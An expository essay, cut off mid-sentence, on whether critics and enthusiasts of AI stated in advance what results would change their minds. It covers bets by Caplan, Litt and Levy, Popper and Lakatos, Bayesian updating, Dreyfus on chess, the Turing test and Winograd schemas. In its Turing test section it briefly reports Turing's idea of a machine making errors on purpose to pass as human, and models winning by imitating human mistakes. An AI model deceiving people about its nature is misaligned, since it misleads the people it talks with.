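# Stated conditions for changing one's mind in debates about AI capability, and whether they held

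## What counts as a stated condition, and when has it been moved?

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI system would be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, although no such paper had yet appeared.

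Arguments about whether machines can reason, plan or understand are hard to settle because there is no agreed test for any of these abilities. Some participants try to get round this by saying in advance what result would change their minds. Such a result is a stated condition. Both critics of AI and people who expected fast progress have stated conditions, and each side often accuses the other of moving the goalposts. This means changing what would count as success after a system has passed or failed the original test, for a reason the speaker had not given beforehand. Judging the accusation requires the original wording, its date, and a rule for telling a fair revision from an evasion.

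Most recent statements of this sort concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers also train through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps matter because a model has to do much of its working in the text it writes. In 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, printed a model's answers to an exam with true-or-false questions. A reader complained that the format made the model answer "true" or "false" before working anything out, though even students get a scratch pad.

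Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during the test. A model with a calculator and notes on its earlier attempts may pass where the same model without them fails, so if a condition names only the model, people may later disagree about whether it was met. They may also disagree if there was contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test items or close copies, because the score may then measure little more than memory.

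### Four kinds of claim

The most sweeping claims hold that no machine will ever do a certain thing, so a single success by any method refutes them. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, recalls that people thought chess "far too complex for any machine to master" until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that people then put their faith in poetry. But Wright is describing a general mood, not a claim by a particular person who could later concede it. Those who cited chess and those who cited poetry may have been different people, in which case nobody changed their stated condition.

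Other claims concern the limits of only one architecture. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues from a thought experiment that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" keeps LLMs from linking words to definite concepts, and therefore from understanding their own dialogues. Nissani grants that the dialogues are fluent, so a more fluent model would not be a counterexample, and an opponent has to find a fault in the argument. Claims about an architecture also depend on what counts as that architecture. A reasoning model that writes and executes code contains an LLM, so a critic who said that "LLMs" could not do some task needs to have specified beforehand whether such a system counts as one.

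A claim that something will not happen before a certain date is much easier to check. At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how long AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and suggested several more years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge had got Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version. This shows only that the guest was wrong about the date, because predicting when something will happen doesn't involve saying what it would mean.

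A claim of the form "passing this test would show ability Y" is only an opinion about what a pass would mean, so it can be wrong even when the forecast of the score is right. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the main reason for caution. An exam written for people works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and the examiner chooses questions that catch those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass without the understanding that a pass would show in a person. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes text that fails to rhyme and then seems to recognise that it doesn't rhyme, a combination that an examiner of human pupils would not think to look for. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

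### The five parts of a usable condition

Operationalisation means turning a vague claim into a test. A speaker can later be held to a condition only if it specifies a task, a class of system, a deadline, a judge, and what the speaker will believe if the condition is met.

Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, specifies the first four in unusual detail. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* in January 2023 that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and he bet $500 that AI would be no exception. The task is to take his six most recent midterms, once each, and get an A on at least five. The system is any AI Barnett selects, and the deadline is 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams as he would a student's, and Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an unfair exam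 and substitute an older one. The terms also cover death and the case where more than four exams prove unusable, but not what Caplan would think about AI if he lost. A reader noticed the gap at once and asked whether exam performance means anything at all.

Three months later GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and had given even odds of an A by 2029. He wrote that base rates had failed him and that this technology was the exception after all. He did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He had therefore changed his mind before the bet was settled, and the ruling on who won will add little to what he has already said.

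Litt's bet has the same gap. The terms in Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, allow the AI no detailed mathematical guidance and up to $100,000 of computing per paper, set the date at March 2030, and make Litt the judge. Litt put up $750 against $250. By February 2026 he had written that he expected to lose, in a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). An OpenAI announcement on 1 August led him to concede. According to Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, an unreleased model had solved ten problems for under $2,000 each, and OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result of each for at least a decade.

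Litt said only afterwards what he had taken such a paper to mean. He told Be Giant that he had imagined a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper. He now thought this "definitely not true", because the models' best work covered a small part of what mathematicians do. If the terms had included that assumption, the first top-level paper would have tested it. Since they did not, his loss showed that he had been wrong about speed but left open what the papers show about mathematical ability.

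Besiroglu and Barnett left out the same part when they themselves bet on slow progress. According to the terms quoted in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would arrive before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. In a comment reproduced on Manifold, one of the two later admitted that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and had missed that he was already on track to lose on existing trends. If a milestone is expected on current trends, reaching it should surprise nobody, and it is hard to say what anyone should conclude from it.

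The terms of a bet can leave out what either person will think afterward, because the two can settle it without knowing that. They do need a task, a system, a date and a judge. The judge matters most when success is partly a matter of taste, as in a three-year bet on whether image generators could draw exactly what a prompt described.

Some people do write down the fifth part. One user of the prediction market site Manifold, who posed the question *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, had believed until recently that only artificial general intelligence, AI with a human's breadth of ability, could solve every problem that a team of Fields medallists can. The same user had been sure until 2022 that explaining jokes would require it too. If a narrower system manages the mathematics, the user wrote, "that will be another big update for me". In the discussion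 of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a wager on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the stake is "epistemic bits", a measure of how much more weight the winner's word should carry afterwards.

### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

The demand that people name a refutation in advance comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In Popper (1957), in *Science*, he traces it to 1919, when he was comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers could look for the shift during an eclipse, and if it was absent the theory was wrong. Adler, however, easily explained a child's case that Popper thought did not fit Adler's theory, though he had never seen the child. When asked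 how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to it.

Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that might well have failed. He also wrote that people can always save a theory after a prediction fails, by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory, but that this always lowers the theory's scientific standing. He called this a "conventionalist stratagem". His precaution against it appears in a footnote on psychoanalysis, where he insists that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

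The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this too strict for science as practised. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, summed up Popper's idea of honesty as stating "the conditions under which one is willing to give up one's position". But Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, remarked that some Newtonian physicists could not have stated any such conditions and would have been as nonplussed by the question as some Marxists were. On his account, a research programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions about the planets' positions and masses and how light travels through the atmosphere. Predicting what an astronomer will see requires both. When the prediction fails, some part of the core or belt is false, but logic alone does not determine which part, and scientists usually adjust the belt.

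Keeping a theory despite contrary evidence is often reasonable. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit drifted in a way that Newton's mechanics did not allow unless some unseen body was pulling on the planet. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought them reasonable. He objected to research programmes whose defenders only patch them to fit contrary evidence. An adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return seventy-two years later. It is degenerating if it only accommodates the latest contrary evidence. Lakatos said this of the Marxist explanations of why revolution had come to backward Russia, which he described as "cooked up after the event".

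A critic of AI may hold, as a core belief, that LLMs recombine text and cannot reason. To make a forecast from this belief, the critic needs an auxiliary assumption, such as that a system which only recombines text could not pass a certain exam. If a model passes, the critic can keep the core belief and drop the assumption. Under Popper's rule, the critic would have to decide beforehand which of the two to give up. Lakatos would let the critic decide afterward, provided the replacement assumption predicts something.

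Caplan's first reaction to GPT-4's A fits the second pattern. He suspected that his own blog post discussing the exam might have got into the training data, though friends assured him that it had not. If contamination explained the grade, the model should do worse on an exam with no earlier version anywhere. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan tested this with the exam for a course he had never taught before, and the model got the highest score in the class. Contamination could no longer explain away the A, so he dropped the idea.

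### What a pass and a failure are worth

Probability theory puts a limit on how far anyone can reinterpret a test. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model can plan in general. The critic names a planning test and says that a model with the ability would pass with probability 0.9, and a model without it with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the critic should hold after a pass:

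(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

After a failure, the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. The model passes, and the critic now says the test was always weak, because a shallow method with no planning would pass with probability 0.6. With that figure, the pass raises belief only to 0.18 / 0.66, or 27%. But the new figure applies to failures as well, so a failure would have lowered belief to 0.02 / 0.34, or about 6%.

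| Chance that a model that cannot plan passes | Chance of a pass, as seen beforehand | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 69% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 27% | 6% |

The second column is the one to check against the record. Anyone who believed the 0.6 figure before the test should have expected the model to pass two times in three, so a critic who confidently predicted failure did not believe it.

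A speaker cannot freely combine the best cell from each row, because the two possible later beliefs, each weighted by its chance of happening, must average out to the starting belief of 20%. If a failure would have cut belief to 3% and a pass raises it only to 27%, the chance of a pass must have been about 70%. The speaker can therefore treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence only if they expected a pass before the test.

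The 0.6 figure may still be right. If somebody built the shallow method and showed that it passes, that would be new evidence and a good reason to trust the test less, including the failures that critics had earlier cited from it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also supports a higher figure for many exams written for people, and anyone who has named such an exam since June 2025 could have allowed for that argument in advance.

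The example simplifies by treating planning as something a model either has or lacks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating abilities this way. If abilities were all-or-nothing, any significant gap between people and models on a task would prove that the models lacked the ability. The paper finds this reasoning in Shojaee and colleagues, who concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that reasoning models do not think. It sees no justification for counting the failures and dismissing the successes. The arithmetic still works, since one can spread the 20% over several grades of planning ability and update each. But one can no longer expect a single test to settle the matter, as Litt found with his small sliver.

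### Six outcomes

A statement about what AI will or will not do can end up in one of six places:

- Met, and belief revised. A system did what the speaker named, and the speaker changed his or her mind.
- Met, and belief kept for a reason given beforehand. The speaker had said in advance why such a result might not be enough.
- Met, and belief kept for a reason given afterwards. This is where moving the goalposts belongs, though a late reason can still be a good one if, like Caplan's suspicion of contamination, it leads to a new test.
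- Deadline missed. The date passed and no system had done it, which vindicates a critic who said "not before 2026" and counts against anyone who promised the result by then.
- Still open.
- No condition stated. The speaker made a claim about AI's abilities or prospects but named no result that would count against it.

The first three depend on the wording of the condition, and a speaker can change their mind before that wording is satisfied. Caplan changed his mind in 2023 while his bet was still open, and Litt conceded his bet while its condition was still open. Such cases need two entries, one for the condition and one for the belief. A single entry of "met" would wrongly imply that AI had already produced the result, while "still open" would leave out the speaker's public change of mind.

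## What did critics and enthusiasts predict before language models?

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made one of the first dated forecasts about machine intelligence and, in the same article, replied to a list of claims that it was impossible. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with an imitation game, now called the Turing test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

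### Turing's list and his forecast

Turing described opponents who accepted what machines could already do but insisted that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing "something really new". He named nobody who held these views, so we can't check whether any of them changed their minds.

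Machines have since done some of the things on Turing's list of abilities they were said to lack. Within about a decade, Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from its own games and had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Language models use words properly by any ordinary standard, and the proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson reported in 2026 is new mathematics. Nobody has a test for whether a machine enjoys strawberries, and Turing thought it would be idiotic to try to build one that did.

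Turing suspected that many of these claims were really about consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that he would not equate machine and brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Observers can check whether a machine has written a sonnet but not whether thoughts and emotions prompted it, so Jefferson could accept the poem and still deny that the machine had met his condition.

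Turing's own forecast was much easier to check. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that a typical questioner would identify the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century, one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Neither had happened by 2000. His storage figure was also too low, at least for the method that eventually worked. Llama 3.1, one of the models that later passed, has 405 billion parameters, which at sixteen bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed.

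### Simon, Minsky and the missing deadlines

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made several forecasts for the next ten years, which Dreyfus (1965) reprints in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided the rules let it compete. Simon also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

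Simon's prediction about chess took forty years to come true. His predictions about a theorem and music didn't specify who would judge whether they had been met, and Dreyfus gives an example of how much that mattered. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice", but the theorem was a schoolroom one about isosceles triangles, and Pappus had found the same proof around 300 AD. A judge with Ashby's standards might have decided that Simon's theorem prediction had come true on time.

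Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it in a text from 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. This is weaker evidence against that reading than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job. Simon also distinguished what was possible "technologically" from what would happen "economically". Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or 1985, so the technological claim was wrong whether the forecast dates from 1960 or 1965.

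It is less clear what Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at MIT, predicted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser notes in Minsky's favor that another researcher accused Darrach of inventing quotations and that the article calls Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own 1967 book is a more reliable source. In it, he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That prediction was also wrong, by any usual length of a generation.

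Some enthusiasts revised their dates. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. He openly changed the date but left the predicted event much the same. By 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was giving a range of five to 500 years, which nobody alive at the time could have shown to be wrong. The most outspoken forecasters were not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

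At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, made a bet that had an answer to Pierce's question. He bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Seymour Papert of MIT and others later joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to £1,250. Any program could enter, and the result depended largely on the rules of chess. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program available, by 3½ to 1½.

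Levy won his bet that no chess program would beat him by 1978, but he lost a game and said afterwards that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. He then offered a prize, with no deadline, for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, did so 4–0 in 1989. That defeat did not refute his prediction, because he had never said that a program couldn't beat him after 1978.

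### What Dreyfus said about chess

It is harder to say what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed. In 1967 he lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. In the popular version, he had declared that computers would never play good chess. Braun (2017), in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

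Hubert Dreyfus's supposed declaration about the limits of computer chess is mostly legend. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacked him for saying that machines could not "play chess", and by the 1990s the press was reporting that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace the ten-year-old claim to a sentence in Dreyfus's 1965 report. That sentence was about one chess program, written by Simon and two colleagues, which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Later retellings turned it into a claim about all computers.

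What Dreyfus did write in 1965 was "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", with two years left on Simon's deadline. That was a fair description of the programs of the day. But he also put chess and Go in a table under "uncomputable games". Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning as a process of elimination:

- A program could follow every possible line of play to the end, but there are at least 10^120 possible games of chess.
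- It could use a shortcut, as in the matchstick game nim, where simple arithmetic gives the winning move. Chess has no known shortcut of this kind.
- It could use rules of thumb to discard pointless moves and search the rest. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts know which moves matter without following rules that anyone could write down.

They conclude that Dreyfus thought computer chess possible in principle but hopeless in practice. In another passage of the report, Dreyfus went further. He argued that a program has to define terms such as "danger", and that if it defines them narrowly "the machine's play will be crude", while if it follows up every consequence it will loop and never move. This is an argument that programmed chess would stay bad, and within two years it looked doubtful.

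On 12 May 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accused him of moving the goalposts. Dreyfus read out his sentence from 1965 and said he had always held that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. He argued that chess is a formal game cut off from the rest of life, so the result had no bearing on whether a computer could cope with everyday situations.

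Dennett was partly right. Dreyfus had already distinguished formal problems from everyday ones in his 1965 report, so he had given that reason long beforehand. But he had grouped chess there with the problems that call for human judgement, and in 1997 he treated it as a matter of calculation without mentioning the change.

His list of methods was also incomplete. Deep Blue searched and discarded moves, but according to Martin and Williams it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave extra weight to moves that strong players had made successfully. This let it use experts' judgement without anyone having to put that judgement into rules. Muehlhauser still finds Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, but objects that Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time, with explicit symbols and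 rules. A reader who took those words literally would overestimate how much of Dreyfus's argument Deep Blue had refuted.

Dennett ended by challenging Dreyfus to name tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, could never do, and to promise not to object later that it had done them in the wrong style.

### Chess, Go and general intelligence

Deep Blue surprised people in the field too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his AI class a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players, and admits he was wrong. His forecast was only about chess, so he did not have to give up any other view.

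In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, and he said he now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

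Hofstadter had said that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue was close to that level, but it could only play chess and plainly could not talk about poetry. He openly gave up the link between chess and general intelligence. Keeping it would have meant believing that Deep Blue had a hidden general intelligence, so his change of mind was reasonable, even though it may look like moving the goalposts. Decades later, he also changed his mind about language models.

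Attention moved to Go, a board game with far more possible moves at each turn than chess. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". George Johnson, who wrote the article, added that such a victory would be a sign that artificial intelligence was starting to match human intelligence. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten more years, though he disliked making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

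Coulom's prediction was off by about eight years and Hut's by about eighty. Johnson made the same mistake as Hofstadter about what a win would show, since AlphaGo could play only Go.

Dreyfus's account of how to play Go held up rather well. His 1965 table lists the right procedure for chess and Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo's approach was close to this. Its neural networks, which had learned from human games and from play against itself, picked out promising moves and judged positions, and a search then worked through the consequences. But AlphaGo ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought could not supply the intuition.

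### The AI effect

Hofstadter's 1979 book also contains the best-known description of how people react to such victories. He wrote that once somebody has programmed a mental ability, people soon stop counting it as part of real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and called it Tesler's Theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later corrected the wording on his CV to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he had said around 1970. Hofstadter's wording could be read as a joke about AI research, whose successes come to be seen as ordinary computing, while Tesler's is about what people are willing to call intelligent. Other writers later called the pattern Hofstadter described the AI effect.

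Turing had written earlier that showing a machine can do something it supposedly can't, and describing how, will not make much of an impression, because people find the method "really rather base". *Happy Deep Blue Day* (Davies, 2006) repeats a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". After Kasparov's defeat, many commentators were tempted to insist that Deep Blue's brute-force search was nothing like Kasparov's thinking, according to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel complained on The NewsHour that people would watch a game played from behind a curtain and call it intelligent if the player was a person, but "just number crunching" if it was a box.

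The AI effect, when used as an accusation, has the same weakness as Wright's remark about chess and poetry, because it includes no example of anyone who changed position. People can also be right to lower their opinion of a task after a machine does it. Before Deep Blue, nobody knew for certain that a machine could beat the world chess champion while being able to do so little else. Learning this was a good reason to treat chess as weaker evidence of general intelligence.

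### Arguments that no performance could refute

Two famous arguments against machine minds have no stated condition for changing one's mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the first in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it from 1989. It starts from Gödel's theorem, which gives a way to construct, for any set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove it, so it is true. Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the person is not a machine running those rules. He applied the same argument to every other machine.

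Turing had already replied to an earlier form of the argument. He wrote that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. The usual modern objection is that a person knows only that if the rules are consistent, the sentence is true, and the rules can prove this conditional statement too. To know that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that the rules are consistent, which is a lot to claim about rules as complicated as those of a whole mind.

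John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does no more than he does in the room.

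No machine's behaviour could refute either argument. However many theorems a machine proves, there is still a Gödel sentence that its rules cannot prove. Searle already assumes that the machine's answers are perfect, so a real machine that gave perfect answers would not refute him. An opponent has to find a fault in the reasoning, and many have tried. Penrose also holds that the brain depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. This could turn out to be false, but the evidence would come from physics and neuroscience.

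In a BBC interview that Martin and Williams quote, Dennett praised Dreyfus for being willing to "put his money where his mouth was", unlike Searle. But Searle was not forecasting what machines would do, so he had no prediction to bet on. He said in 1980 that perfect conversation would not persuade him, so he would not be changing his position if he said the same after a machine conversed well.

Someone who relies on Searle's argument cannot also point to a chatbot's blunders as evidence that it doesn't understand. As the arithmetic of the planning test shows, if a machine without understanding is just as likely to pass a test as a machine with it, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about whether the machine understands. It would be evasive to predict that no machine will ever hold a proper conversation and to bring in the Chinese Room only once one does.

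### The Turing test in 2025

The Turing test itself was not passed until a quarter of a century after the date Turing gave. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, first released in 2025) used the full version with two witnesses. Each interrogator held two text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. A model passed if interrogators did no better than chance, meaning they took it for the human about half the time.

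Some models received only a basic prompt, which gave some background and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. To check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a later round they extended the games to fifteen minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

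| How often interrogators took the system for the human | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

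With the persona, every model passed, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real person. Turing had forecast only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Both models met that lower standard even with the basic prompt. Across both groups, interrogators were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama.

Some people interested in the test did not accept the result as final. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the 2025 version, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, wanted further conditions met before anyone said that AI had passed. Such demands are fair if they predate the result, as some did. Neither Dennett nor the inventor Ray Kurzweil had said that five minutes of chat would be enough. Dennett, who died in 2024, had argued in 1985 that the test was strong enough to show thinking, but he meant a searching interrogation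 with no limits on subject. Kurzweil, who also treats the test as decisive, had agreed in 2002 to bet on a version with hours of interviews.

Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Turing had foreseen this tactic and described a machine that would make arithmetic errors on purpose so that its accuracy did not reveal it as a machine. He also imagined interrogators asking about sonnets and chess, but only 12% of games in Jones and Bergen's experiment included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk.

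The lowest scores in the table best support their reading. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a proof, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions, yet interrogators took the two for human about equally often. A test that cannot separate them is a poor measure of intelligence, so there is equally good reason to discount GPT-4.5's pass, GPT-4o's failure, and the decades of earlier failures that people took as evidence that machines could not think.

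## Which tests of understanding did critics name, and did AI pass them?

In 2011 Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed a replacement for the Turing test that a machine could not win with small talk or a false identity. It uses pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

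"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People see this at once, apparently because they know how things fit into containers. The examiner shows the machine one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and asks what is too big or too small. A trick that ignores the last word, such as always picking the nearer noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it will be right only half the time. Levesque named the pairs Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

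Critics of language models later gave many other examples that they said required understanding. Some claimed that models couldn't do a particular thing, which a later model could refute by doing it. Nothing a model writes could refute the other kind of claim, that text alone cannot carry meaning. Several critics made both kinds of claim.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) considered two claims about a machine that passed their test. The stronger was that it would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Defending that would have meant arguing with philosophers such as Searle, so they preferred the weaker claim that the machine would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They found it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could determine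 who "they" refers to in Winograd's own pair of sentences, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

But they also wrote that if statistical methods worked better than programmed knowledge, "so be it". A few paragraphs later, they added that a system using statistics alone would not be in the spirit of the test. People could therefore cite the paper either to accept or to reject a winning system that relied on statistics.

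The best program at a 2016 contest got 58% right, and nobody won a prize, according to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives language models' best scores on the standard 273 sentences as 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People got 92% on a large sample of the same schemas. Both models had been trained on similar pronoun problems, but GPT-3, which had not, scored 88.3% in 2020.

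Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, now gave up their claim about what a pass would mean. They and their co-authors concluded that solving the schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They wrote that it had been a mistake to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Others had raised this reason with them before the defeat, although they gave it themselves only afterwards, which looks like moving the goalposts. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email to expect "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the schemas without any understanding. In 2012 another researcher asked whether a pass alone would convince them. They also had some evidence, since systems that chose the right noun could not reliably pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

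Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might have a machine answer open questions about a long document, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. People now use chatbots for both every day. Kocijan and colleagues didn't say what success would show, so the suggestion doesn't commit them to any conclusion.

### The octopus and "any pure LM"

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of text can teach a language model meaning. They use "language model" for any system that has learned only by predicting text. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding, in their account, is working out what a speaker intends by an expression. They argue that a language model has seen only the expressions, so it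 cannot learn how they relate to what people use them to communicate.

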